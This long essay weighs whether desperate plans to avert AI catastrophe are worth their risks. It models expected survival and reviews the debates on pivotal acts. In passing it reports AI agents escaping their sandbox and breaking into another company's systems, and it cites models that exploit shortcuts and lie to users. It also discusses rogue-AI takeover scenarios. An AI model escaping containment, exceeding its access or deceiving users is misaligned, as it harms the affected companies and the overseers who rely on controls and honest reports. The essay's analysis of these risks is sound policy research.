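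A pessimist can reply that the superforecasters don't deserve a quarter of the weight, and that humility should trouble optimists too. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, makes the second point against philosophers who confidently dismiss the risk. It argues that they must either be sure the danger is negligible or think people should ignore a danger that is not negligible, and that both positions are unreasonable. But such humility does little to support gambling. It raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones, and towards the middle of the scale a gamble is worth taking only if it rescues about as large a share of doomed worlds as it ruins of safe ones. A risk of 20 or 50 percent is ample reason to spend a great deal on safety, or to stop development altogether as Scher and colleagues want, but it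 is a poor reason to try something desperate.

### Easy worlds and hard worlds

The calculation so far has varied d while holding a and b fixed. But evidence that alignment will go badly is often also evidence that the gamble will go badly, and this is a much more serious problem for the argument than uncertainty about d.

Suppose that alignment is either easy or hard, and that hard worlds have a probability of 80 percent. By default, people survive in 60 percent of easy worlds and 2 percent of hard ones. Their overall chance of survival is

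0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 2% = 13.6%

so the baseline risk is 86.4 percent. Somebody now proposes a gamble that would let people survive in 40 percent of easy worlds and 4 percent of hard ones:

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2%

The gamble lowers the overall chance of survival, even though it doubles the chance in hard worlds, which are four times as likely as easy ones. The default gives a 13.6% chance of survival, and 12 of those percentage points come from easy worlds. The gamble loses 4 points in easy worlds and gains only 1.6 in hard worlds, because the chance of survival there is tiny even when doubled.

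A pessimist who thinks the world is probably hard can easily make the mistake of favoring whatever works best in a hard world. If people do survive, the most likely reason is that the problem was easier than the pessimist feared, and a desperate plan can reduce the chance of survival in that case. With these survival rates, the gamble raises the overall chance of survival only if the probability of a hard world is above 91 percent, which corresponds to a baseline risk of about 93 percent.

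The same effect appears in the break-even ratio. The rescue rate a is an average over doomed worlds, about 91 percent of which are hard in this example. New evidence that makes hard worlds more likely raises d, but it also lowers a, because an even larger share of the doomed worlds are then hard ones, where hardly anything works. The gambler therefore can't raise d in the formula and leave a unchanged.

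A defender of gambling can answer this objection by finding a plan that relies less on alignment. Such a plan might give people a 30 percent chance of survival in easy worlds and a 10 percent chance in hard ones, perhaps because it stops the dangerous development instead of trying to make it safe. The overall chance would then be 14 percent, slightly better than the default's 13.6. So the objection doesn't rule out every gamble, but it does show how good a plan has to be. This one makes survival five times as likely in hard worlds, which only just makes up for halving the chance in easy ones.

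### Are the high estimates overconfident?

Part of the case against high estimates is that doubts about the steps in an argument for doom compound. Such an argument usually requires several things to be true: somebody builds superintelligence, its goals differ from what its developers intended, nobody notices in time, it gains enough power to get its way, and so on. If each of six steps has an 80 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of only 26 percent. For the conclusion to reach 75 percent, the steps must average over 95 percent each, and for it to reach 90 percent, they must average over 98 percent.

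Extinction in particular would be hard to bring about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the world and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so even the collapse of civilization wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. This is a good reason to lower an estimate of extinction risk, but a weaker reason to lower an estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe in the broader sense, since people could permanently lose control of the future while billions of them were still alive.

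The usual reply is that disaster doesn't depend on any one chain of events, because several routes lead to it. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (January 2026) describes two. A rogue AI could take over quickly, or people could gradually hand over their power until they had none left. The essay says that complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. If there were four independent routes, each with a 30 percent chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one did would be 76 percent.

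But that total assumes the four routes are independent. If the same fact, such as the difficulty of alignment, decides whether all four are open, the total could be as low as 30 percent. The sceptic's chain can instead produce an estimate that is too low. Someone who learns that the early steps have held may become nearly certain of the later ones, and a person who estimates each step separately can easily miss this. Neither calculation is worth much without a view on how its parts depend on each other, and people usually disagree about that to begin with.

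Agreement is also weaker evidence when it comes from shared assumptions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey's question. The median answer was 10.0 percent, and nine tenths of the answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than among human experts. These answers should not count as 241 separate opinions, because developers train their models on much of the same text. To a lesser extent, the same applies to agreement among people who have worked at the same few companies and read the same forums, whether their shared estimate is 90 percent or 1 percent.

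Forecasters earn trust by making many predictions and seeing how often they come true, but nobody can build that kind of track record with human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a single outcome is very weak evidence for or against an estimate, because people can survive a danger that looked overwhelming or die of one that looked remote. If someone puts the risk at 90 percent and everyone lives, the estimate may have been wrong or people may have been lucky.

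People can score forecasts of AI progress, and the superforecasters have done badly on them. In the 2022 tournament, they and the specialists also predicted how soon AI would reach various milestones. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters missed by more. The superforecasters gave about a 2 percent chance, and the specialists about 9 percent, that an AI system would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had reached gold-medal level.

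The tournament's results so far seriously weaken the lowest estimates of catastrophe, to the extent that those estimates assumed AI would arrive slowly. They also make it less likely that there will be many more years for careful work. But a person can predict every benchmark correctly and still be quite wrong about whether the resulting systems will turn on anybody. The results are evidence about how soon the dangerous period will come, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous it will be. They are a good reason to raise an estimate of 0.38 percent, but they don't justify an estimate of 95 percent.

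The most direct objection to high baseline estimates is that they assume other people's reactions to the risk won't change. People have been reacting. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment the company had set up for them and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

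If more accidents of this kind would bring more restraint, the forecast has to include that restraint. With the AI Futures Project's two numbers, an even chance that the government imposes the regime of safety cases lowers the baseline from 75 percent to 57.5 percent. The ratio a gamble needs to break even then more than doubles, from 0.33 to 0.74.

Pessimists can fairly answer that a reaction matters only as far as it reduces the danger. A petition by itself doesn't reduce it, a partial pause may last only a few weeks, and Westover worries that a government could set up an impressive regime under which the companies carry on as before. The signatories of the July statement complain that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Still, someone who wants to gamble because the default is hopeless has to explain why all of these efforts will fail, not just point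 out that none has succeeded yet.

### Success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, wrote one of the fuller replies to the pessimists in a 2023 essay, *Success without dignity*, whose title plays on Yudkowsky's "death with dignity". He argued that even if the effort to prevent an AI catastrophe barely grows and nobody has a surprising new insight, the world has a decent chance, meaning more than 10 percent, of avoiding an AI takeover.

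Karnofsky's hopeful story has two stages. In the first, developers build AI systems of roughly human ability that do what people intend, either because this turns out to be easy or because fairly simple measures work, such as training some AI systems to find flaws in others. In the second, these systems greatly outnumber any misaligned ones, and people use them for alignment research, for monitoring and for demonstrating the danger to governments. Karnofsky thought this danger was likely by default. He found each of the main objections to his story plausible but less than 50 percent likely: AI might leap far past its supervisors before anyone had safe systems to help, dangerous ambitions might come along with ability, and attackers might have a lasting advantage over defenders.

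Karnofsky expects people to handle AI badly, with weak standards and careless companies, but thinks they might avoid catastrophe anyway. He thinks most successful ventures look like a "dumpster fire" from up close, and his examples of humanity dealing with a global threat include the eradication of smallpox.

A "more than 10 percent" chance of avoiding catastrophe is compatible with a baseline risk of nearly 90 percent. Karnofsky disagrees with the pessimists at least as much about what to do at that level of risk. Someone who believes that only a miracle can save humanity will value little except buying time for the miracle and finding the genius who might produce it. Karnofsky thinks the outcome could go either way over a wide range of circumstances, so any additional research, security, regulation or even good public relations improves the odds. In the threshold model, he puts the world's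 effort close enough to the threshold that raising the average is worthwhile. The scenarios in which he expects humanity to survive are also mostly ones where it was lucky and the problem was manageable, and a desperate plan is most likely to ruin those scenarios.

Parts of the essay are out of date. In 2023, Karnofsky was reassured that developers trained their best models almost entirely by having them predict text, with only a little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for getting results. He guessed that this would change for the worse, and developers now rely on reinforcement learning far more. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current models, especially those trained to reason at length, tend to exploit unintended shortcuts and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. That makes the easy worlds less likely than they seemed in 2023, but still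 possible, since people did at least catch the models doing these things.

Karnofsky said that, with a lot more thought, he could imagine becoming about 70 percent confident in the views of Nate Soares, MIRI's president and one of the firmest pessimists. He doubted that most people were in a position to be even that confident. If Soares being right roughly means that we live in a hard world, then 70 percent confidence in his views puts the chance of a hard world at 70 percent, rather than the 80 percent in the earlier example. The gamble then does even worse, cutting the chance of survival from 19.4 percent without it to 14.8 percent with it.

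## What a failed gamble can cost

A failed gamble can take away more than a small chance of survival if some outcomes are worse than the default catastrophe, or if the other ways of surviving are worth more than the gambler thinks. Desperate plans look attractive at a high baseline risk because that small chance seems to be all people have to lose.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of vast and very long-lasting suffering. Advanced AI might cause such suffering if alignment almost works. A superintelligence with no interest in people would probably kill them while doing something else, but one with a slightly wrong idea of what people need might keep them alive indefinitely in terrible conditions. Some people who worry about s-risks would therefore prefer an AI with completely alien goals to one that its developers had nearly aligned.

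A permanent dictatorship could also be worse than extinction. In an earlier example, a future under the permanent control of a small group was worth half as much as ordinary survival. If the group were cruel, that value might fall below zero.

To see how much such outcomes matter, score survival as 1, extinction as 0 and the worse outcome as −k. Let u be the chance of the worse outcome by default, and v its chance if somebody takes the gamble. With s and g as the chances of survival by default and through the gamble, the gamble is worth taking when

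g − s > k(v − u)

Suppose a gamble raises the chance of survival from 5 to 10 percent, but also raises the chance of the worse outcome from zero to 1 percent. If k is 10, the gamble scores 0.10 − (10 × 0.01) = 0, while the default scores 0.05. The 1 percent risk makes the gamble worse than the default, even though the gamble doubles the chance of survival.

Nobody can measure k, but people can estimate their own by imagining a choice between certain extinction and a lottery that ends in either survival or the worse outcome. Someone whose k is 10 thinks the worse outcome is ten times as far below extinction as survival is above it, and would take the lottery only if the chance of survival were above about 91 percent.

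| k | Chance of survival at which the lottery matches certain extinction | Largest added chance of the worse outcome that a 5-point gain in survival can justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 83% | 1% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.05% |

Some people's k is higher than any in the table. One commenter on Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post told others never even to think about a desperate plan that increased s-risk, and said they would much rather just die.

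A defender of gambling has two good replies. First, the worse outcome may be so unlikely that even a large k hardly matters. Lasting torment requires a system that cares about people in a particular wrong way, and most alignment failures may kill everyone instead. Second, only the difference between v and u matters. If developers are going to build superintelligence anyway, the default already includes some chance that they almost align it and some chance that a tyrant controls it. Those outcomes therefore count against a gamble only if it makes them more likely, and a gamble that halves their probability has another point in its favour.

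A large k is also uncomfortable for the critics, because it can make the default score lower than extinction. With k at 10, a default with a 5 percent chance of survival and a 1 percent chance of the worse outcome scores −0.05. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that the most obvious way to reduce s-risk would be to make extinction more likely, and didn't find this appealing. Another replied that the obvious schemes for doing this were fit for a supervillain and would probably increase s-risk after accounting for side effects.

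Very bad but very improbable outcomes can be used to argue for almost anything, and the mere possibility of one shouldn't count for much. The objection is strongest against a gamble that would make the worse outcome more likely in some specific way, such as a plan that relies on a hastily aligned superintelligence or gives one group power that nobody can take back. It is much weaker against an attempt to stop AI development altogether.

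War is different because even a terrible war isn't worse than extinction, though it can still be worse than the default. Suppose a government tries to force a rival country to stop developing AI and starts a war that kills a billion people. If AI would have killed everyone ten years later, those billion people each lose up to ten years of life. If AI would have turned out well, they lose all the years they would have lived.

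The war could also leave the danger from AI in place, or increase it. One reader in the same discussion could imagine a third world war being a great thing, because each side would wreck the other's data centres and chip factories. Someone replied that such a war would more likely make governments finally notice AI and spend trillions of dollars racing each other to build it, and everyone would then die even sooner.

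### The exchange over desperate plans

In the same comment section, a reader posting as rank-biserial argued that a cornered rat should always fight, and asked about "Hail Mary strategies" that people had discarded as too risky. Someone sarcastically asked in reply whether those strategies perhaps had significant downsides if they failed. The same person favoured "Hail Mary strategies that don't explode when the passes fail", so that a failure would not also destroy the futures that still had some hope.

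In football, a team that throws an incomplete long pass loses one play. The next play starts from the same spot, and the team still has its quarterback. A desperate plan to avert an AI catastrophe might instead prevent other people from trying something else.

Rank-biserial admitted that most of the discarded plans had serious downsides, but still had some hope for mass propaganda. It could persuade people to shun AI researchers, stop the supply of advanced chips indefinitely and even set computing power back by a few years. Yudkowsky asked whether the world would then be saved. Rank-biserial said the aim was only to give alignment research more time for a miracle. Yudkowsky asked how likely these strategies were to work, or the world was to survive after gaining another three or six years. Rank-biserial conceded that the odds were low, and didn't claim to be good at judging probabilities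 below 1 percent.

Yudkowsky then said that the plan meant doing the bad thing, and that almost everyone would die anyway even if it worked. He advised rank-biserial to step back and not damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources, learning what they could and watching for the first signs of good news. He thought the worlds that survive are ones where such people are still around and still trusted.

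The post itself argues more broadly against abandoning ethics in despair. Breaking a moral rule may save the world without side effects in a thought experiment, but in real life the world doesn't get saved, and the side effects are usually obvious to everyone except the person with the plan. Yudkowsky gives the example of lying about how much hope there is in order to raise money. If good news did arrive, people would have to coordinate quickly on a response, and they would have no reason to believe the liar.

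The commenter rank-biserial thought people should break ethical rules for an improvement as small as one in 100,000. Another commenter replied that they took the post to mean that most people can't tell whether such a plan would help slightly or hurt slightly, and tend to guess wrong. Suppose the default chance of survival is 5 percent, and the rule-breaking plan has one chance in a thousand of ruining it. The expected loss is then 5 in 100,000, five times the hoped-for gain. Nobody can estimate the side effects of a propaganda campaign to within one part in a thousand, so a claimed benefit that small is no reason to act.

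Another reader objected that people who talk about side effects and unintended consequences sometimes seem to be looking for a reason to keep a rule they would feel uncomfortable breaking. People can easily stop looking for consequences, good or bad, once they have reached the conclusion they wanted. The objection has some force, because caution has side effects too, and someone who counts only the harm from acting will always decide to do nothing.

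Yudkowsky allows that there might be something to discuss if breaking the rules would really save the world, but he denies that any such plan is available. His argument works well against plans with tiny or vague benefits, which include most of the plans people propose in despair. To reject a plan with a large and well-understood benefit, a critic would have to name the particular side effects that outweigh it.

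### Bounded bets

A bounded bet is a risky plan whose failure leaves the other chances of survival about as good as before. To see how much difference this makes, let p be the chance that a plan works. If the plan fails, a share r of the default chance of survival, s, remains. The overall chance of survival with the plan is

p + (1 − p)·r·s

When r is 1, this is greater than s for any p above zero. When r is 0, the plan must have a better chance of success than the default.

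| Share of the default chance left after failure (r) | Chance of success needed if the default is 10% | Chance of success needed if the default is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Anything above 0 | Anything above 0 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| None | 10% | 25% |

Consider a default chance of avoiding catastrophe of 10 percent. A plan with a 2 percent chance of success is a good idea if failure would lower that default chance to 9 percent, but not if failure would lower it to 5 percent. People who argue about whether a plan is too much of a long shot often consider only its chance of success, p. The fraction of the default chance lost if the plan fails, r, matters at least as much.

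The benefits of bounded bets can also add up. Suppose the default chance of survival is 10 percent and people try ten bounded bets, each with an independent 2 percent chance of success. The overall chance of survival rises to about 26 percent. With a single gamble that works 20 percent of the time and destroys every other chance when it fails, the overall chance is 20 percent. People who make the ten small bets also don't have to decide in advance which one is best.

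This figure is optimistic because it assumes that the bets are independent. If alignment is hard, many research programmes might fail for the same reason, and ten bets would then be worth little more than one. The bets also compete for money and capable people.

Unusual research is the clearest example of a gamble that does little harm if it fails. One participant in the debate wanted more work on directions that will probably fail but would help a great deal in the world as it is if they succeeded. When one fails, the loss is usually some salaries and a few years of a few people's careers, and other researchers learn what doesn't work. Yudkowsky was similarly relaxed when rank-biserial turned to human enhancement, which in this debate mostly means using genetic technology to raise a generation of exceptionally able researchers. He doubted there was enough time but favoured starting anyway.

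The loss from a failed political long shot can also be limited. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested trying to win office in one small voting district, then in larger ones, until the democratic countries supported a programme that included not building dangerous AI. This is very unlikely to work, but the commenter proposed a trial in one or two districts, for a month or two each, so an early failure would take at most about four months. Someone else in the discussion suggested that people who hope to ban AI development should first try to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. If they won, they would gain useful experience, and if they lost, they would learn sooner that they had been too optimistic.

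Whether a bet's losses are bounded depends heavily on how people carry it out. A losing election campaign does little harm if the candidate was honest, but may do a lot if the candidate lied or made AI safety look partisan. Even modest projects can have wider effects than their organisers expect. When asked how an AI safety conference could do harm, one reader gave examples including a speaker who discusses eugenics and embarrasses the whole field, and a charismatic speaker who attracts money to a project that turns out to speed up dangerous AI.

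A failed gamble can also destroy chances that depend on luck. In its card-game comparison, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* notes that a losing player can hope the opponent fails to draw good cards. The equivalent for AI might be a technical obstacle that delays every developer for several years. People can benefit from such luck only if they haven't already staked everything.

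### What waiting is worth

A gamble can destroy chances that don't exist yet, too. Suppose a gamble would succeed 20 percent of the time if somebody took it today. If they wait, there is a probability x that a better path opens, such as a treaty or a breakthrough in alignment, and that path succeeds 60 percent of the time. If no such path opens, they can still gamble later, though the chance of success will have fallen to 15 percent. The chance of survival from waiting is

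0.60x + 0.15(1 − x) = 0.15 + 0.45x

This is greater than 20 percent once x is greater than 0.05/0.45, or about 11 percent. Someone who thinks it 85 percent likely that nothing better will turn up can still be right to wait, because waiting loses only 5 percentage points if nothing turns up and gains 40 if something does. Economists call this benefit option value, the value of keeping a choice open until you know more.

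In another comment under Yudkowsky's post, a reader argues that you should refuse a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling all you own and a 49 percent chance of bankrupting you if you expect more opportunities to bet later. If you took that bet ten times in a row, you would have about a 1 in 840 chance of staying solvent. The post's proposal to measure progress in log-odds, a scale on which each doubling of a tiny chance counts about equally, also fits the idea of making many modest improvements.

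The gambler's best reply is that waiting can also eliminate the chance to gamble. The example depends heavily on the assumption that a late gamble is nearly as good as an early one.

| Chance that the late gamble succeeds | x must exceed |
|---|---|
| 15% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 27% |
| 0% | 33% |

The catastrophe might also happen while people wait. If there is a 25 percent chance of that, x must exceed 26 percent if the late gamble is still worth 15, and 44 percent if it is worth nothing. A better path counts towards x only if people would recognise it and manage to take it, which a pessimist may reasonably doubt.

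Yudkowsky is pessimistic but still sees some value in delay. He once wrote that if careful developers could hold back while others caught up, a world that ended a year later was still better than one that ended immediately, and added, "Maybe the horse will sing." The line comes from an old story about a condemned man who promises to teach the king's horse to sing within a year. He explains that in that time the king may die, the horse may die, or the horse may learn to sing.

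Another participant in the 2022 discussion noted that many ways of slowing technology would make people's lives much worse. That sacrifice might be worth considering if it secured humanity's whole future, but hardly if it only delayed the same catastrophe by three years. So extra time is worth a great deal only if people are likely to do something useful with it.

### A model of a twelve-month pause

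Gan, an economist, has tried to estimate what a year could be worth. The model covers the 18 months in the AI Futures Project's example, where the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent.

In the model, danger comes from two sources. There is a risk in every month that a model of a given ability exists, which grows with its ability, and a further risk in each advance to a stronger model. Safety research reduces both. If h is the monthly danger from the current model, k* the danger per unit of progress, f the speed of progress and S the stock of safety knowledge, the overall rate of danger is

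(h + k*·f)·e^(−S)

A pause removes the danger from new advances while it lasts, but not the danger from the existing model. Whether the pause helps therefore depends on how much people learn during it and how dangerous the existing model is.

Gan had no measurement of how productive safety research is, so he or she chose a value to match the AI Futures Project's other number, the 40 percent risk under a regime of safety cases. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual 5 percent of computing power going to safety research. To bring the risk down to 40 percent, each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. The fall from 75 percent to 40 percent is therefore an input to the model, not a result.

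In a more ambitious pause, the company also shifts to safety research the half of its computing power that normally goes into building stronger models, and the risk falls to 15 percent. Safety research then gets eleven times its usual share of computing power, but knowledge grows only 2.16 times as fast because Gan assumes diminishing returns.

In this model, a pause helps much more if it starts early. AI improves slowly at first and very quickly at the end, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A pause at the beginning adds little risk because the existing AI system is not very dangerous, and nearly all of the danger that research could reduce is still ahead. After about month 16 or 17, depending on how much computing power goes to safety research, a pause increases the risk because the company spends extra months with a very dangerous system and little progress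 remains for the research to make safer.

These numbers considerably raise the chance of success a gamble needs to be justified. A gamble that works 40 percent of the time is much better than the 25 percent chance of survival at full speed, but much worse than the 85 percent after the ambitious early pause. Suppose the gambler doubts that safety research will work at all, so that the pause gives people an 85 percent chance of survival if the research works and about 25 percent if it doesn't. The pause is still better than the gamble if the research has more than a 25 percent chance of working.

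The answer depends mostly on how productive safety research is. Under Gan's formulas, if research were half as productive and the full-speed risk were still 75 percent, the ambitious pause would leave a risk of about 37 percent instead of 15. If people learned nothing from the research, slowing down could do harm. Gan finds that one set of limits on computing power, which extends the 18 months to 30, would then raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, because people would live with dangerous systems for longer.

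It also matters whether early lessons apply to later systems. If half of all safety knowledge becomes useless as AI advances across the full range, an immediate pause leaves a risk of about 31 percent. If stronger models also make research three times as productive by the end, the best time to pause is about nine months in, which would bring the risk to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately.

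Gan acknowledges the model's limits. In the model, companies obey the rules, and regulators can measure the danger and tell safety research from work that makes AI stronger, which is hard in practice. Computing power grows at the same rate regardless of the rules, though a company under restrictions might buy more of it to catch up. The danger ends once AI surpasses the top experts, which is a convenient assumption, since a superintelligence might become dangerous only afterwards. The sizes of the effects come from people's judgments rather than data. The model supports the claim that, under fairly broad conditions, early pauses are worth more than late ones more strongly than it supports the claim that any particular pause would reduce the risk to 15 percent.

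The model includes a rival developer only as a deadline. Gan allows at most 12 months of delay because the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country's closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A full 12-month pause would use up that lead. Someone whose gamble depends on being ahead could then no longer take it, and in the earlier example would need at least a one in three chance of a better path to justify waiting. A gamble that depends on political support could improve with time if accidents persuaded more governments that the danger was real.

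## Pivotal acts

A careful company that leads its rivals by a year can spend that year on safety research, but the rivals will still catch up. Supporters of pivotal acts want the company to use its lead and its AI to take one action that ends the danger from everyone else.

Yudkowsky's definition is stricter. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), he reserved the term for actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and he warned people not to stretch it. He compared the future to dealing cards from a deck until an ace appears, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. Raising the chance of a red ace from 10 percent to 90 would be pivotal, while raising it from 50 percent to 51 would be very welcome but not pivotal. He wanted to stop researchers from presenting easy, respectable work as vital to humanity's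 survival.

### One careful project is not enough

In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated the danger with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, in an online chat that MIRI had set up. Yudkowsky said that, even in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few developers had AI that could destroy the world. Those developers might have the sense not to push it that far, he argued, but after that too many others would have the same AI, and one of them would use it in a way that destroyed the world.

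The risk grows with the number of developers, even if most of them are careful. If each has an 80 percent chance of handling such AI safely, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is 33 percent with five developers and about 1 percent with twenty.

Yudkowsky gave the argument in more steps in *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. He argued that people can't simply decide not to build dangerous AI, because the chips are everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading. Two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, he wrote, five others will be able to. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. He mentioned that exception in passing, but such a halt later became MIRI's main policy.

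A developer also can't solve the problem by building something weak and safe. Yudkowsky noted that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one doesn't stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The first developers therefore have to use their AI to do something very large that stops everyone else.

People kept looking for a "pivotal weak act", something that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do that would still stop every other developer. Yudkowsky thinks no such act exists, because if stopping the others didn't take a very powerful AI, people could do it now. He gave the example of an AI that posts scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate, which he thought would be "cool" but would not stop the next developer.

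Ngo suggested using AI to do alignment research faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would need an AI that can write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and that such an AI would be more dangerous than one that only does engineering. He said he would be extremely interested if someone could save the world with an AI that only proved mathematical theorems, but he didn't know how to do that.

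Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train and run advanced AI. He meant it to illustrate scale and called it a mild overestimate of the power that the real act would need. Elsewhere he called it unrealistic, because an AI that could find and destroy chips all over the world without hurting anyone would be needlessly hard to align. He had an easier act in mind but didn't say what it was, because he thought every known pivotal act was too extreme for respectable political discussion. If the chip example outraged anyone, he could tell them that he didn't actually plan to do it. One reader doubted that this had ever reassured anybody, since destroying other people's chips would be an act of war and Yudkowsky had admitted that his real idea was similarly extreme.

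Another reader asked whether a government would back the team, since otherwise the nearest authority would presumably arrest them and take their AI. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't see how anyone would realistically get into a position to carry out the act, even with alignment solved. He didn't expect the owners of any big AI company, or the governments of the countries where these companies work, to knowingly agree to it. He thought this problem looked much less impossible than alignment, but he didn't know how to solve it either.

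### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticised this reasoning in two posts, the second titled *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company to build powerful, safe AI should use it to shut down all the others by force.

Critch accepts most of their argument. He agrees that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that once a first group has built it safely, another project will probably build an unsafe version if the group allows the others to continue. He changes only "the group allows" to "the world allows". It then follows that somebody must stop the other projects, but not necessarily the first group.

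He also describes how that might happen. Before a company has AI powerful enough for a pivotal act, it will probably develop other abilities that surprise people. The company can show these to influential outsiders who have no stake in the race and didn't think such things were possible. They can then help bring in regulation, so the company doesn't have to act alone at the last minute.

This route needs time. A demonstration that persuades a parliament after two years is useless if the developer's lead is three months. The route helps only if alarming abilities appear well before the truly dangerous ones, and if governments that see them restrict development instead of racing to get them. Yudkowsky expected neither. For Critch to be right, both need only be likely enough to make this route better than a plan that also has a very small chance of working.

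Critch also objects that merely intending a pivotal act does harm, years before anyone could carry one out. A company with this plan has to hire people willing to take an extremely hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions won't want to work with them. As the company grows, its employees will start to distrust each other too, since any of them might object to the plan or have a different one. A chief executive would have to wonder whether an employee willing to break the law for the greater good might one day steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company. If the team ever gets a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves.

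If rivals know that the winner intends to destroy everyone else's work, they have a strong reason to finish first, and they may also fear for their own safety. Both the incentive and the fear make them take more risks, so the intention lowers s, the default chance of survival, even if the act never happens.

One commenter thought the company's intentions would hardly matter, because a team with a truly aligned AI would ask it for advice, and the AI would talk them into a pivotal act if it was a good idea and out of one if it wasn't. This may be right about the final decision, but it doesn't undo the years of suspicion before that decision, and rivals who can't tell whether the AI is aligned would have little reason to be reassured.

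Critch thinks humanity should develop a way to shut AI down in an emergency, for example if an AI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. But he objects to AI companies planning to have this power themselves. If they use AI to exercise it, they also add the risk that the AI is deceiving them.

### Pivotal processes

Critch agrees that humanity may need to change course drastically, but his alternative is a pivotal process, a gradual effort by many institutions that reaches the same end as a pivotal act. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it, with each country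 installing the devices on its own territory.

He claims that this is safer and more practical than having one institution do everything, because it can happen piece by piece, doesn't alarm everyone at once, and doesn't depend on staff who are prepared to act like villains. He doesn't predict that it will work, and he admits that getting so many institutions to cooperate is very difficult.

Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the world dictatorship that operated these devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He thought Critch's plan sounded milder because it was vaguer, and that nobody could tell whether it was milder until Critch filled in the details.

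Other readers tried to fill in the details and found problems. The system would have to recognise a rogue AI. An inaccurate system would shut down everybody's computers if it reacted quickly and miss the rogue AI if it reacted slowly. An accurate system would either have to stay accurate without updates as AI changed, or receive updates that gave attackers more ways in. One reader also asked what the system should do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia without that country's agreement.

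These problems would arise no matter who built the system, so they are objections to the example more than to the idea of a process. A process mainly changes who agrees to the plan. Countries that install such devices on their own territory have consented to them, which is much better than having a company impose them. But other countries may refuse, and Critch's post does not answer Yudkowsky's question about them.

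Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, welcomed pivotal processes as an addition but didn't want people to rule out pivotal acts. He suspected that something sudden and local would be necessary, even if it was much milder than destroying all the chips. One possibility was to use AI to run fast digital copies of the best human thinkers, who could monitor AI development and step in where it became dangerous. He also worried that plans with many steps and participants are harder to check for flaws, and that committees might delay a good plan until it was too late.

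Bensinger distinguished two meanings of "safer". A plan can be less likely to cause a disaster, or less likely to be followed by one. When US regulators blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a careful AI company that refuses ever to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to destroy the world itself, but its refusal does not stop another company from doing so.

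### A gamble, or the key to a lock?

Another commenter under Critch's second post argued that people who think doom is very likely may favour "variance-increasing acts", while people who are only somewhat more optimistic will be much less keen, particularly if nobody knows how good or bad the results could be.

Bensinger agreed with this in general but thought it was the wrong way to understand pivotal acts. He compared a pivotal act to a specific key that opens a specific lock, and denied that it is a "hail mary", a desperate attempt to get another roll of the dice. He thinks good outcomes require people to do several particular things, probably including a pivotal act.

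If the default is hopeless and people only want another roll of the dice, almost any drastic plan has some appeal. But if survival depends on finding the right key, as in Bensinger's comparison, nearly every drastic plan would fail, and trying one may prevent a better plan from working later. Someone who accepts that comparison should therefore reject most desperate schemes, as Yudkowsky does.

Bensinger is also right that people can support a pivotal act without valuing variance. The plan still only has to make g, the chance of survival with it, greater than s. But even someone who is certain they have the right plan can fail to carry it out. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI that could do the necessary task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Most people would call that a gamble, but it is a very good one if extinction is otherwise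 almost certain. Yudkowsky adds that developers who got that far could probably reduce the risk to below 5 percent with slightly more effort, because the hard part is getting an AI that isn't practically certain to kill everyone.

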